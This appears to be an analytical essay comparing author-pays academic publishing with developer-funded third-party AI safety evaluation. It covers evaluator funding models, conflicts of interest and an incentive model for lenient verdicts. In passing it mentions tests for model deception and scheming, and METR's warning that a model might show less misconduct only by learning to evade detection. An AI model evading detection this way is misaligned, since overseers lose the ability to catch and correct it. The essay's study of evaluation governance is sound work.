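# Who pays the evaluator: lessons from author-pays publishing for third-party AI safety assessment

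## What author-pays publishing and AI evaluation have in common

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about the model's safety. Typical tests measure whether a model could deceive the people who supervise it, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Many evaluators depend on fees, free computing or access to unreleased models from the developers they assess.

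Academic publishing has about two decades of experience with a similar arrangement. In author-pays publishing, authors or their institutions pay the journal that decides whether to publish their papers. Some journals took the money without evaluating the papers. Librarians, funders and editors have since tried a range of remedies, with mixed results. Their experience is relevant wherever the party being evaluated pays the evaluator, whether that party is the author of a paper or the developer of an AI model.

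### What a journal does, and who pays for it

Few readers of a scientific paper could check it, because they would have to repeat the experiment or at least work through the data, which takes time and specialist training. Yeo-Teh and Tang (2021) point out in *Wilfully submitting to and publishing in predatory journals* that policy makers, funders and lay people cannot make much sense of the raw data, so for them the published paper is the research record. They need somebody competent to have read it first, and journals provide this through peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to other researchers in the field, reads their criticisms, and then rejects the paper, asks for changes or accepts it.

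Even honest peer review is unreliable. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also cite studies in which reviewers often missed major errors, and they note that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring review quality. An outsider who finds a bad paper in a journal therefore cannot easily tell whether the reviewers read it carefully and missed the fault or hardly looked.

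Subscriptions, paid mostly from library budgets, long covered the cost of publishing journals. Open access publishing, which gained strong academic and government support in the early 2000s, removed that income by making papers free to read online. Many journals replaced it with an article processing charge (APC), a fee collected when they accept a paper, though some open access journals charge neither authors nor readers and rely on other funding. *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) estimates that APCs totaled $0.59 billion in 2014 and $2.76 billion in 2023. The number of open access articles rose from 1.5 million to 3.9 million over the same period, so total fees grew considerably faster than output. The estimate is based on list prices, and accounting for discounts or waivers would lower it.

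### Predatory journals and their disputed edge

Most people use "predatory journal" to mean one that charges fees but misrepresents or skips the review it claims to provide. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term in 2010 and kept a public list of journals he suspected. Others developed their own criteria, and by 2019 there were more than 90 checklists.

In April of that year 43 people from ten countries, among them publishers, funders, researchers, librarians and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on a definition. It took them twelve hours of discussion and a three-round Delphi survey, a method in which participants answer questions, receive feedback on the group's answers, and answer again. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, a comment in *Nature* with 32 further co-authors, published the result. Predatory journals and publishers,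 on this definition, are "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship", and four marks identify them:

- false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) or a misrepresented editorial board;
- departures from best editorial and publication practice, such as having no policy on retractions;
- a lack of transparency, for instance about fees or about how editors reach decisions;
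- aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation, typically flattering e-mails to researchers who work in some other field.

An "and/or" links the marks, so a journal need not show all four.

Grudniewicz and colleagues deliberately left the quality of peer review out of their definition, and they call this their most controversial choice. They left it out because many legitimate journals also keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders can't assess them. They dropped intent to deceive on similar grounds, since intent is hard to prove and a poor but well-meaning journal can look as bad as a fraudulent one. The definition therefore relies on things an outsider can observe, such as websites, policies and e-mails, and doesn't measure whether a journal provides competent review, which is what readers want from it.

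Not everyone accepts this. Yeo-Teh and Tang argue that the stringency of review is the most important criterion. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors and publishers, bases its own definition on deception and disregard for quality assurance. According to *Canadian academics' use of predatory journals*, the Ottawa wording has drawn criticism and some scholars reject it. Šamárek and Martinek call the boundary "fuzzy", and their comparison of four well-known lists found 72 journals listed as legitimate in one source and predatory in another.

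Legitimate but lax journals are the hard case. They have real editors and honest price lists, but their reviewers approve papers with little scrutiny. The Ottawa definition may well not class them as predatory, yet a reader who relies on their review is hardly better off than with a predatory journal. The word "predatory" also doesn't fit when authors know exactly what they are buying, as some do. Part of the Ottawa group wanted a term that would acknowledge researchers who willingly pay for an extra line on their CVs. In those transactions, the journal and the author both get what they want, and whoever later trusts the paper bears the loss.

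### From a model to a paragraph in a system card

An evaluator's work on a new model usually starts with an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate confidential contracts case by case, settling the scope of the work, the access and the right to publish. The developer then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that is often unreleased. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), this access is typically through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The evaluator sees the model's outputs but little of its internal workings. Sometimes the developer also provides a variant with fewer safeguards, so that the tests measure what the model can do and not just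 what it refuses to do. Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days.

Assessors' work in that window varies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions. An outside assessor may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from them. It may examine the same safety claims with its own methods, which can include trying to break the model's safeguards. Or it may provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity, by designing a test for internal use. This last function is closer to consulting than to evaluation, so readers learn little from a bare statement that a developer "worked with third parties".

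The findings go to the developer, which may mention them in its system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests run on a model. Anthropic, for example, summarized one piece of outside work on its model Claude Fable 5.1 in a sentence. Having judged the risk from automated AI research to be low, it added that external testing by METR, a non-profit evaluator, "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic used similar wording for an earlier release. From such a sentence, readers learn whether the evaluator agreed but not what the evidence was. Evaluators sometimes publish fuller accounts, but Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the methods and at times even the evaluator's name.

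An evaluation of this kind differs from an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it. An audit systematically examines a company's records, practices and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. For example, measuring how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether the company really restricts the model as its safety policy promises. Auditors are third-party evaluators that use non-public information to check claims and practices against a standard.

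The difference matters in practice. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a future model might show less misconduct only because it had learned to evade detection. METR added that a traditional test before release could not determine whether this had happened, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, full auditing did not yet exist for the most capable ("frontier") models, though they counted a few reviews as early examples at the lowest level of assurance. Illinois has since passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

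### The two systems side by side

| Role | Author-pays publishing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated party | Author | Developer |
| Object of the judgement | Paper | Model, or claims about its safety |
| Judge | Journal | Third-party evaluator |
| Verdict the evaluated party hopes for | Acceptance | Favourable report |
| People who rely on the verdict | Readers | The public or a regulator |
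| Body that vouches for the judge | Index | Accreditor |

The bottom row needs some explanation. A whitelist is a published list of journals (or evaluators) that have met stated criteria. An index, such as Web of Science or the Directory of Open Access Journals, is a database that works as a whitelist for journals. Beall's list was a blacklist, which names those that its compiler judged untrustworthy. Accreditation, which goes further than either, is formal approval by a body that can also withdraw it. AI evaluation has very little of this so far. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators currently exist. Several US states are working on one version of the idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO),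 a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness.

Elsewhere in the table the match is approximate. At a journal, the publisher collects the fee, the editor decides, and outside reviewers, usually unpaid, supply most of the judgement. An evaluator's own staff do the testing, and any fee goes to their employer. A journal's verdict is to accept or reject a paper, whereas a report on a model can be favourable by degrees, through a soft phrase, an omitted finding or a test that nobody ran. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing an AI evaluation often remain implicit. This makes leniency harder to demonstrate than in publishing, where a critic can at least point to a terrible paper that was accepted.

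The danger in both systems is capture, which means that an evaluator, or the body that oversees evaluators, serves the interests of the evaluated party instead of those of its readers. A predatory journal is an extreme case because its business plan relies on capture from the first issue.

### Payer, chooser and trigger

"Who pays the evaluator?" combines three questions: who provides the money, who chooses the evaluator, and what event triggers payment.

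The author, or often the author's university or research funder, pays the APC. The author also chooses the journal and can try another after a rejection. The APC is due only if the journal accepts the paper, which makes it a contingent payment, one that depends on the verdict. These features don't have to occur together. If a journal charged for every submission, authors would still choose it and pay it, but it would earn the same from a rejection as from an acceptance.

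British financial regulation can separate paying for a review from choosing the reviewer. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an expert review of a firm by what it calls a "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, the firm always bears the cost, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. When the regulator does, the firm pays a reviewer who does not owe the appointment to the firm.

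Company auditing usually follows an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the company pays its auditor and, as a rule, chooses it. Kalkar and colleagues say that frontier AI companies now do the same with their evaluations. Outsiders cannot see what triggers payment, because the contracts are confidential. Even if the fee is flat and due whatever the result, the evaluator still has an interest in winning the next contract.

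Removing the fee settles only who pays the evaluator. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model). Developers still largely choose who evaluates them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they decide who receives access to their models and in what form. An evaluator's need for models and information that only the developer can grant is called access dependence.

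METR has also evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. DeepSeek had published the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so METR needed nobody's permission. METR initiated the evaluations and took no fee, but it could begin only once the models were public.

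## Who funds AI safety evaluators today

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, a little over two per card.

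The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and government bodies. One analysis found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance, but the same would probably be true of any field with few interested donors. The result doesn't show that the concentration has influenced a verdict.

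A bigger limitation is that the study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and contracts can prevent disclosure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors, and one excerpt classes the agreement's terms as confidential. An assessor bound by that clause could not publish its fee without permission. Counting citations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert work.

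Few organisations carry out outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues give METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, alongside government bodies in the United States and Britain. Several have published their funding terms, which differ a good deal.

### Developers as paying clients

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors in money, API credits (free use of its models) or both. It says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer.

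Apollo Research charges for its work and has argued publicly that evaluators should. It specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organisation says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It sets four limits:

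- it refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome;
- it refuses miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate;
- it recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation;
- it refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule prohibits the equivalent of an article processing charge (APC). The second stops a developer from rewarding a favorable report with a grant, and the third covers conflicts such as an employee owning shares in the developer. None of them removes the evaluator's interest in being hired again, which is strong when there are only a few possible clients. The published rules also don't limit how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer.

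Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that had given the project a legal home, to become a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. Apollo made the change mainly because it expected demand for its evaluations to keep growing and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

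The new company raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build a product arm. Its first products monitor and control AI agents that write code. The company had an outside firm value the intellectual property it needed, then bought that property from the nonprofit at that price.

Apollo's plan to sell tools creates a conflict of interest that the 2025 rules don't clearly cover. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which may include developers whose models it evaluates. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they sell services to the companies they evaluate. Apollo's published rule on outside money mentions grants and investments but not sales. A developer could therefore become a valuable customer of the product arm while the research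 arm is testing its models.

Part of Apollo's answer is to keep its product team separate from its research team. It has also reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so mission directors will hold a third of the votes both at that size and if the board grows to six. The other directors can outvote them unless mission directors have powers beyond an ordinary vote.

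### Donors' money and developers' tokens

METR, by contrast, relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR gives no total with this list, but Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts its share of the Audacious Project money at $17 million.

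METR has also tightened its rules on individual donors. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to donations from developers' employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. The stricter rule makes sense because employees often own shares in their company and could lose money if a report is damaging.

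METR still receives free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR doesn't count these as funding, whereas OpenAI lists API credits among its forms of compensation. How METR uses the tokens matters more than what they are called. Tokens spent testing the developer's own model give METR nothing beyond the means to do the evaluation. But when METR uses free tokens for everyday engineering, they replace something it would otherwise have to buy, so they are more like income. METR acknowledged this in the same appeal, where it listed free model access among the reasons it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

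The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded the nonprofit think tank to work out how auditing of frontier developers should function. It plans pilot audits but does not aim to become a large audit firm. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include several foundations, the insurer AI Underwriting Company, and non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the money.

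AVERI thus takes gifts that METR would refuse. Brundage defended them in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), saying that employees who give "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible for people who choose to donate to an auditing institute, though they still have a financial interest in their employer. The insurer has a financial interest too, but it has reason to want strict audits, because an insurer that covers AI risks loses money if an audit misses a danger.

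### Paid work under a cap

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches and tests the robustness of AI systems, combines the two approaches. It charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from these developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its annual total. No single developer can therefore withdraw more than a tenth of FAR.AI's revenue. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from this work.

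The financial cap does not address confidentiality. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and hand over the intellectual property from contract work, so it often cannot comment publicly on its tests of unreleased models. It says that it never signs away its freedom to comment on publicly available models, and that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish.

A 10% cap also means that the remaining 90% must come from elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement, lists Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters for 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund, and the published policy does not settle whether grants from that fund should count towards the 10%.

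### Public budgets

Government institutes do not need fees or donations. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models at public expense. UK AISI argues that third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". An evaluator working for a client usually tests what the client has asked about, while one with its own budget can examine a risk that no developer wants to pay to investigate.

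Public funding also has weaknesses. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may not welcome a damaging report about one of them, and a new government can cut the evaluator's budget. Few countries have a publicly funded AI safety institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which examines evaluation in Africa, notes that the first wave of these institutes concentrated permanent capacity in a few high-income countries. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, according to the public record, no dedicated computing power.

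### Fees or donations

Apollo wants evaluation to become a thriving field modelled on larger, established industries, and says this requires paying evaluators fairly. It presents this as an interim position until the field reaches a state where other mechanisms may be promising. FAR.AI adds that working for free would subsidise private companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of model ability, gives the same reason for charging its partners at least as much as industry consultants would.

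METR defends its refusal of payment from developers by saying, in *Why donate?*, that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Part of METR's job is to assess developers' arguments about the safety of their own models. A reader who distrusts those arguments has less reason to distrust METR's assessment of them if the developer isn't paying for it.

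Apollo has the stronger argument on cost. Evaluation is expensive because it needs scarce specialists. Kahn reported that AVERI aimed to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Developers create the risk and profit from the models, so they should pay for evaluation rather than charities. They could do so without hiring the evaluator themselves, for example through the common fund that Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes.

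The evidence on scale is less clear. Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to grow, yet FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, mostly on grants. Apollo also has investors paying for its product arm, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. Its example therefore doesn't show that developers' evaluation fees alone can sustain a large evaluator.

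The Illinois law quoted by Charnock and colleagues will require an audit of every large frontier developer each year, whether or not a foundation wants to fund the audit. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a robust system. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that funding for a single project can produce a good evaluation but does not sustain a team that follows models through successive updates. This criticism applies equally to short grants and to developers that pay for one test at a time.

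Refusing developers' money hurts METR most when it comes to salaries. METR says it needs people who might otherwise work at the frontier companies, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. Without strong researchers, even an independent evaluator may miss the flaw in a developer's argument. METR has to compete with those companies' "skyrocketing" pay, and it says that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. Kahn reports that developers often hire away the few people with the right mix of skills. Fees from developers would help evaluators compete, and a company like Apollo can in principle offer its staff shares, which a nonprofit cannot.

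Donations have paid for a few in-depth public assessments, but they are unlikely to cover an annual audit of every large developer, so auditors will probably have to charge somebody. METR's model also leaves it dependent on developers for access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with them had affected some of its decisions.

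### Where the donors' money comes from

Evaluators that refuse developers' money depend more on donors, and the same donors often fund more than one evaluator. The table compares the published funding lists of METR, AVERI, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. A dash means the list does not name that funder. Some lists omit smaller donors, so the funder may still have contributed.

| Funder | METR | AVERI | FAR.AI | Epoch AI |
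|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Geoff Ralston | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates and sums for nearly all its donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, roughly 96% of the total for which amounts are listed. Of that, $22.7 million came from a single grant in October 2026. These figures leave out contract income, including paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Even so, losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch AI far more than losing any other donor.

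Epoch AI has another financial link to the companies it studies, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says that the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio and that any gains would give it more resources in the situations where its work matters most. That may be sensible financial planning, but it also means that bad news about the industry could reduce the value of Epoch AI's savings.

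Critics worry about the donors' personal and financial ties as well as their small number. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, points to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job there directly influenced any grant. Its objection is that there is no safeguard to prevent this.

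Its second example is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. According to the article, Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Epoch AI's list includes a $600,000 gift from him in January 2025.

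Tallinn's funding of SaferAI is an ordinary financial conflict of interest, because an investor can lose money if a rating damages the company. Karnofsky has a family and professional tie to a grantmaker, which could influence grants without anyone intending it but is harder to trace to a particular decision. Neither funder writes the evaluations. The article reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score more than once and that its published criticisms are specific. This is some evidence against favouritism, though a rater can criticise a company and still rank it too high.

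The organisations concerned have answered some of this. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the concentration of funding in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", which the newsletter cites. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for work on capability evaluations, saying that governance based on AI capabilities relies on accurate evaluations. Epoch AI says that it discloses research sponsorship from industry and that it asks whether it will have full editorial independence when choosing partners. These replies address disclosure and intent, but an evaluator with one dominant donor must still worry about that donor's next decision.

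METR has spread its funding across many donors, and no single donor provides a majority of AVERI's. Outsiders can check how funding is divided more easily than they can judge a funder's intentions. But dividing funding among donors protects an evaluator's independence less if those donors share friends or investments, which a published list of names won't reveal.

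## How payment can bias a verdict

A financial tie to a developer gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. A rough calculation helps to tell whether that reason is strong or trivial. It also shows why a rule that would fix the incentive at a journal may do little for an AI evaluator.

### When leniency pays

Imagine a case in which the honest verdict is unfavourable, such as a paper that deserves rejection or a model with worrying test results. The evaluator can report this plainly or go easy on the author or developer. Going easy pays when

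*a* + *rV* > *qL*

The left side is the gain from leniency. The term *a* is the money a favourable verdict brings the evaluator, minus any cost of granting it. An adverse verdict has a chance *r* of costing the evaluator future business worth *V*, so leniency saves *rV* on average. On the right side, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and *L* is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

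This inequality is a simplification for comparing the two fields, not a result from the economic literature. It includes only money, though most evaluators also want to get the answer right. It therefore shows the direction of the financial incentive but does not predict what a particular evaluator will do. Evaluators also don't have to make this calculation consciously. One who hopes to keep a client may accept a convenient explanation for an odd result without noticing that they would have questioned it elsewhere.

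Two examples with invented figures show how the terms work. A journal nets $1,700 from each paper it accepts and is considering a weak one. If it accepts the paper, there is a 2% chance that someone will show it should have been rejected, which would cost the journal $50,000 in lost submissions. The author is one of thousands, so *rV* is close to zero. The journal therefore gains $1,700 by accepting the paper, against an expected loss of $1,000.

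For example, an AI evaluator might charge a flat fee, so *a* is zero. A damning report has a 30% chance of costing it $2 million in contract renewals. A softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would do $10 million of damage to its reputation. On average, leniency saves the evaluator $600,000 and costs it $500,000, so it gains from softening the report even though its fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

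| Invented case | *a* + *rV* | *qL* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | $1,700 | $1,000 | Leniency, by $700 |
| Journal, *q* doubled to 4% | $1,700 | $2,000 | Strictness, by $300 |
| Evaluator | $600,000 | $500,000 | Leniency, by $100,000 |
| Evaluator, *r* cut to zero | $0 | $500,000 | Strictness, by $500,000 |
| Evaluator, *q* doubled to 10% | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | Strictness, by $400,000 |

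Cutting *r* to zero would not reduce the journal's incentive to be lenient, which comes entirely from the acceptance fee. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but the evaluator is already paid a flat fee and still gains from leniency, which helps it win the next contract. Assigning evaluators at random would bring *r* close to zero, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, included random assignment.

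A small rise in *q*, the chance of exposure, is enough to make leniency unprofitable in both cases. The threshold is 3.4% for the journal and 6% for the evaluator. No real organisation knows its chance of exposure that precisely, so a modest error in estimating it could change whether leniency looks profitable.

The loss *L* depends on the journal having a reputation. A journal that nobody respects has almost nothing to lose, so leniency is profitable whenever the fee exceeds its costs. Predatory journals are roughly in this position. A respected journal could end up there too if a scandal ruined its reputation, because it would then have little financial reason to reject the next bad paper.

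### What economists derived about journals

Publishers were arguing about this incentive before author fees became common. In 2004, the chief executive of Elsevier, a large subscription publisher, told a House of Commons committee that payment from authors created "an inherent conflict of interest". A representative of Blackwell Publishing said that the subscription model favours rejection. Harold Varmus, who founded the open access publisher Public Library of Science (PLoS), called that argument "rubbish".

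McCabe and Snyder (2004), in *A Model of Academic Journal Quality with Applications to Open-Access Journals*, quote the exchange and build a model to examine it. The model has a single journal with no competitors. Submissions are either good or bad, and authors don't know which kind they have written. The editor recognises every good article but catches only some of the bad ones, and a more talented editor catches more. If half the submissions are good and the editor catches 80% of the bad ones, the journal accepts 60% of what it receives, and one published article in six is bad. Readers benefit only from good articles but spend effort on every article they read. Authors benefit from having readers.

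McCabe and Snyder first assume that a journal can commit to accepting only articles its editor believes are good. Under this assumption, the most profitable subscription price rises, or at least never falls, as the editor's talent increases. If being free to read is profitable for a strong journal, it is also profitable for a weaker one, so open access is more likely among weak journals. This is because poor screening improves an author's chance of acceptance but makes the journal more tiresome to read, so the journal charges authors more and readers less.

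This result depends on two conditions. An author's benefit from one more reader must exceed the reader's effort plus the cost of delivering the article, and readers' valuations must meet a technical condition on how much they vary. Without these conditions, the pattern can reverse. The model has no general result for a non-profit journal that maximises social welfare while breaking even. In one numerical example only the weak journal goes open access, while in another only the strong one does, because the weak journal accepts more papers and needs subscriptions to cover the cost of processing them.

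Later work further weakened the link between author fees and low quality. Mueller-Langer and Watt found in *Optimal pricing and quality of academic journals and the ambiguous welfare effects* (2021) that open access can be the most profitable choice for a high-quality commercial journal as well as a low-quality one. They assume that a journal can raise its quality without publishing fewer papers. They support this assumption with data from economics journals, but it may not hold in other fields.

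These results all concern which journals choose author fees. In *Open Access and Academic Journal Quality*, McCabe and Snyder (2005) use a shorter version of their model to examine a separate question, whether the fees then tempt a journal to lower its standards. In this version, the journal can no longer commit in advance to a standard. It sets its prices, receives submissions and subscriptions, and only then decides what to accept, with no reputation to protect.

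If a journal's acceptance fee exceeds the cost of accepting one more article, the journal publishes everything, including articles that its editor knows are bad. If the fee is below that cost, it publishes nothing. If the two are equal, the journal has no financial reason to overrule its editor, and it can collect the rest of its income through submission fees. It then earns as much as a journal that could commit in advance to following its editor's judgment.

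McCabe and Snyder leave out future business and reputation, so only *a* remains in the inequality. A fee that just covers the cost of acceptance brings *a* to zero. This protection is weak because it leaves the journal indifferent between good and bad verdicts, and any small extra reward for leniency would make it favor leniency.

A journal can also be too lax while keeping to the minimum standard it announces. *The Pricing of Academic Journals* (Jeon and Rochet, 2009) models such a journal. Its referees judge quality perfectly, authors know how good their own articles are, and readers know the journal's average quality before they decide whether to read. The standard can still be wrong for society, because the journal ignores some of the costs and benefits of publishing.

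Suppose a non-profit association runs a journal to maximise its readers' total benefit. If readers pay, their subscriptions must cover the full cost of reviewing and publishing each article. The association also ignores what authors gain from publication, so it rejects some articles that society would want published. If authors pay, the association no longer takes the publication cost into account. It accepts articles until the quality of the weakest one only just justifies the average effort of reading it, which is too low a standard.

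Jeon and Rochet prove this for one family of distributions of article quality and reading costs. They also assume that authors are willing to cover the full publication cost, and that this cost is higher than the fixed benefit an author gets from having a paper published. Under the same assumptions, an author-pays journal that tries to maximise its impact chooses the same low standard.

They don't conclude that author fees do more harm than good. In the non-profit model, an author-pays journal produces more social welfare than a subscription journal if it has at least as many readers. But it can have fewer, because its lower standard may drive away more readers than free access attracts.

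Jeon and Rochet use a simpler model for a commercial journal, with identical readers and only two grades of article. A subscription journal publishes no weak articles, since each one reduces what readers will pay. An author-pays journal may add weak articles until readers are about to stop reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading an article takes 5 units of effort, while a good article is worth 10 units to the reader and a weak one 4. The journal can publish five weak articles for every good one, because the six are worth 30 units in total and take 30 units of effort to read.

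The journal doesn't always gain from accepting weak articles. It charges every author the same fee, so to attract weak articles, whose authors will pay less, it has to lower the fee for everyone. This is profitable only if six small margins add up to more than one large one. Otherwise the journal accepts only the good articles, as a subscription journal would. The final version, *The Pricing of Academic Journals* (2010), therefore describes only a tendency for open access to push a journal's standard below the efficient level, whether the journal pursues readers' benefit, impact or profit.

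An AI evaluator could be in the same position without deceiving anyone. It might publish a modest standard and apply it faithfully, but the standard could still be too low because the developer pays for the evaluation while the public bears the risk.

### When reputation keeps standards up

Author-pays journals can be highly selective. *PLOS Biology* charged authors $2,900 per accepted paper and ranked second among biology journals by impact factor in 2015. Harnad (2008) observes in *Approaches to Open Access in Scientific Publishing* that a rejection costs such a journal revenue, but authors prefer to publish in journals known for high standards. A journal whose reputation brings in $5 million in fees would be foolish to risk it for $1,700, because with the same 2% chance of exposure as in the invented example, the expected loss would be $100,000.

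Competition can strengthen this effect. *Academic Journal Prices in a Digital Age* (McCabe and Snyder, 2007) models a market that any journal can enter, where authors want the prestige of appearing alongside good papers. If serving an extra reader involves no fixed cost, each level of article quality ends up with its own journal or journals, so strict and lax journals coexist and authors with strong papers choose the strict ones. But the model assumes that journals commit to their standards, so it explains why selective journals attract authors but not what stops those journals from cheating.

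A journal can reduce this bias through the way it pays its editor. McCabe and Snyder (2004) point out that an owner can pay the editor a wage that doesn't vary with profit. The editor then earns nothing extra by accepting a paper, and will protect the journal's standing if they care about it. Varmus made a similar point about PLoS, whose reviewers had no direct interest in the journals' fate. An AI evaluator could likewise keep its testers' pay separate from client revenue, though testers in a small organisation would still know which client covers their salaries.

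Reputation keeps an evaluator strict only if somebody eventually notices bad verdicts and the people choosing the evaluator care about them. Authors who just need another line on their CV don't care, and a journal that serves them has little reason to be strict. A reputation worth protecting also takes time to build. The *New Journal of Physics*, an author-pays journal that began in 1998, had only recently started to cover its costs from fees when Harnad wrote ten years later. The learned societies behind it could tolerate the earlier losses, but Harnad doubted that a commercial publisher's board would. He also reported that several journals at BioMed Central, a commercial publisher, had until recently told editors to accept papers "in the absence of compelling reasons to reject".

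Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict when they rate bonds for the companies that issue them. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) found in a theoretical model that agencies inflate ratings more when the expected damage to their reputation is smaller, which corresponds to a smaller *qL*, and when more investors take ratings at face value. An evaluator's reputation therefore protects the public less if most readers take its reports at face value.

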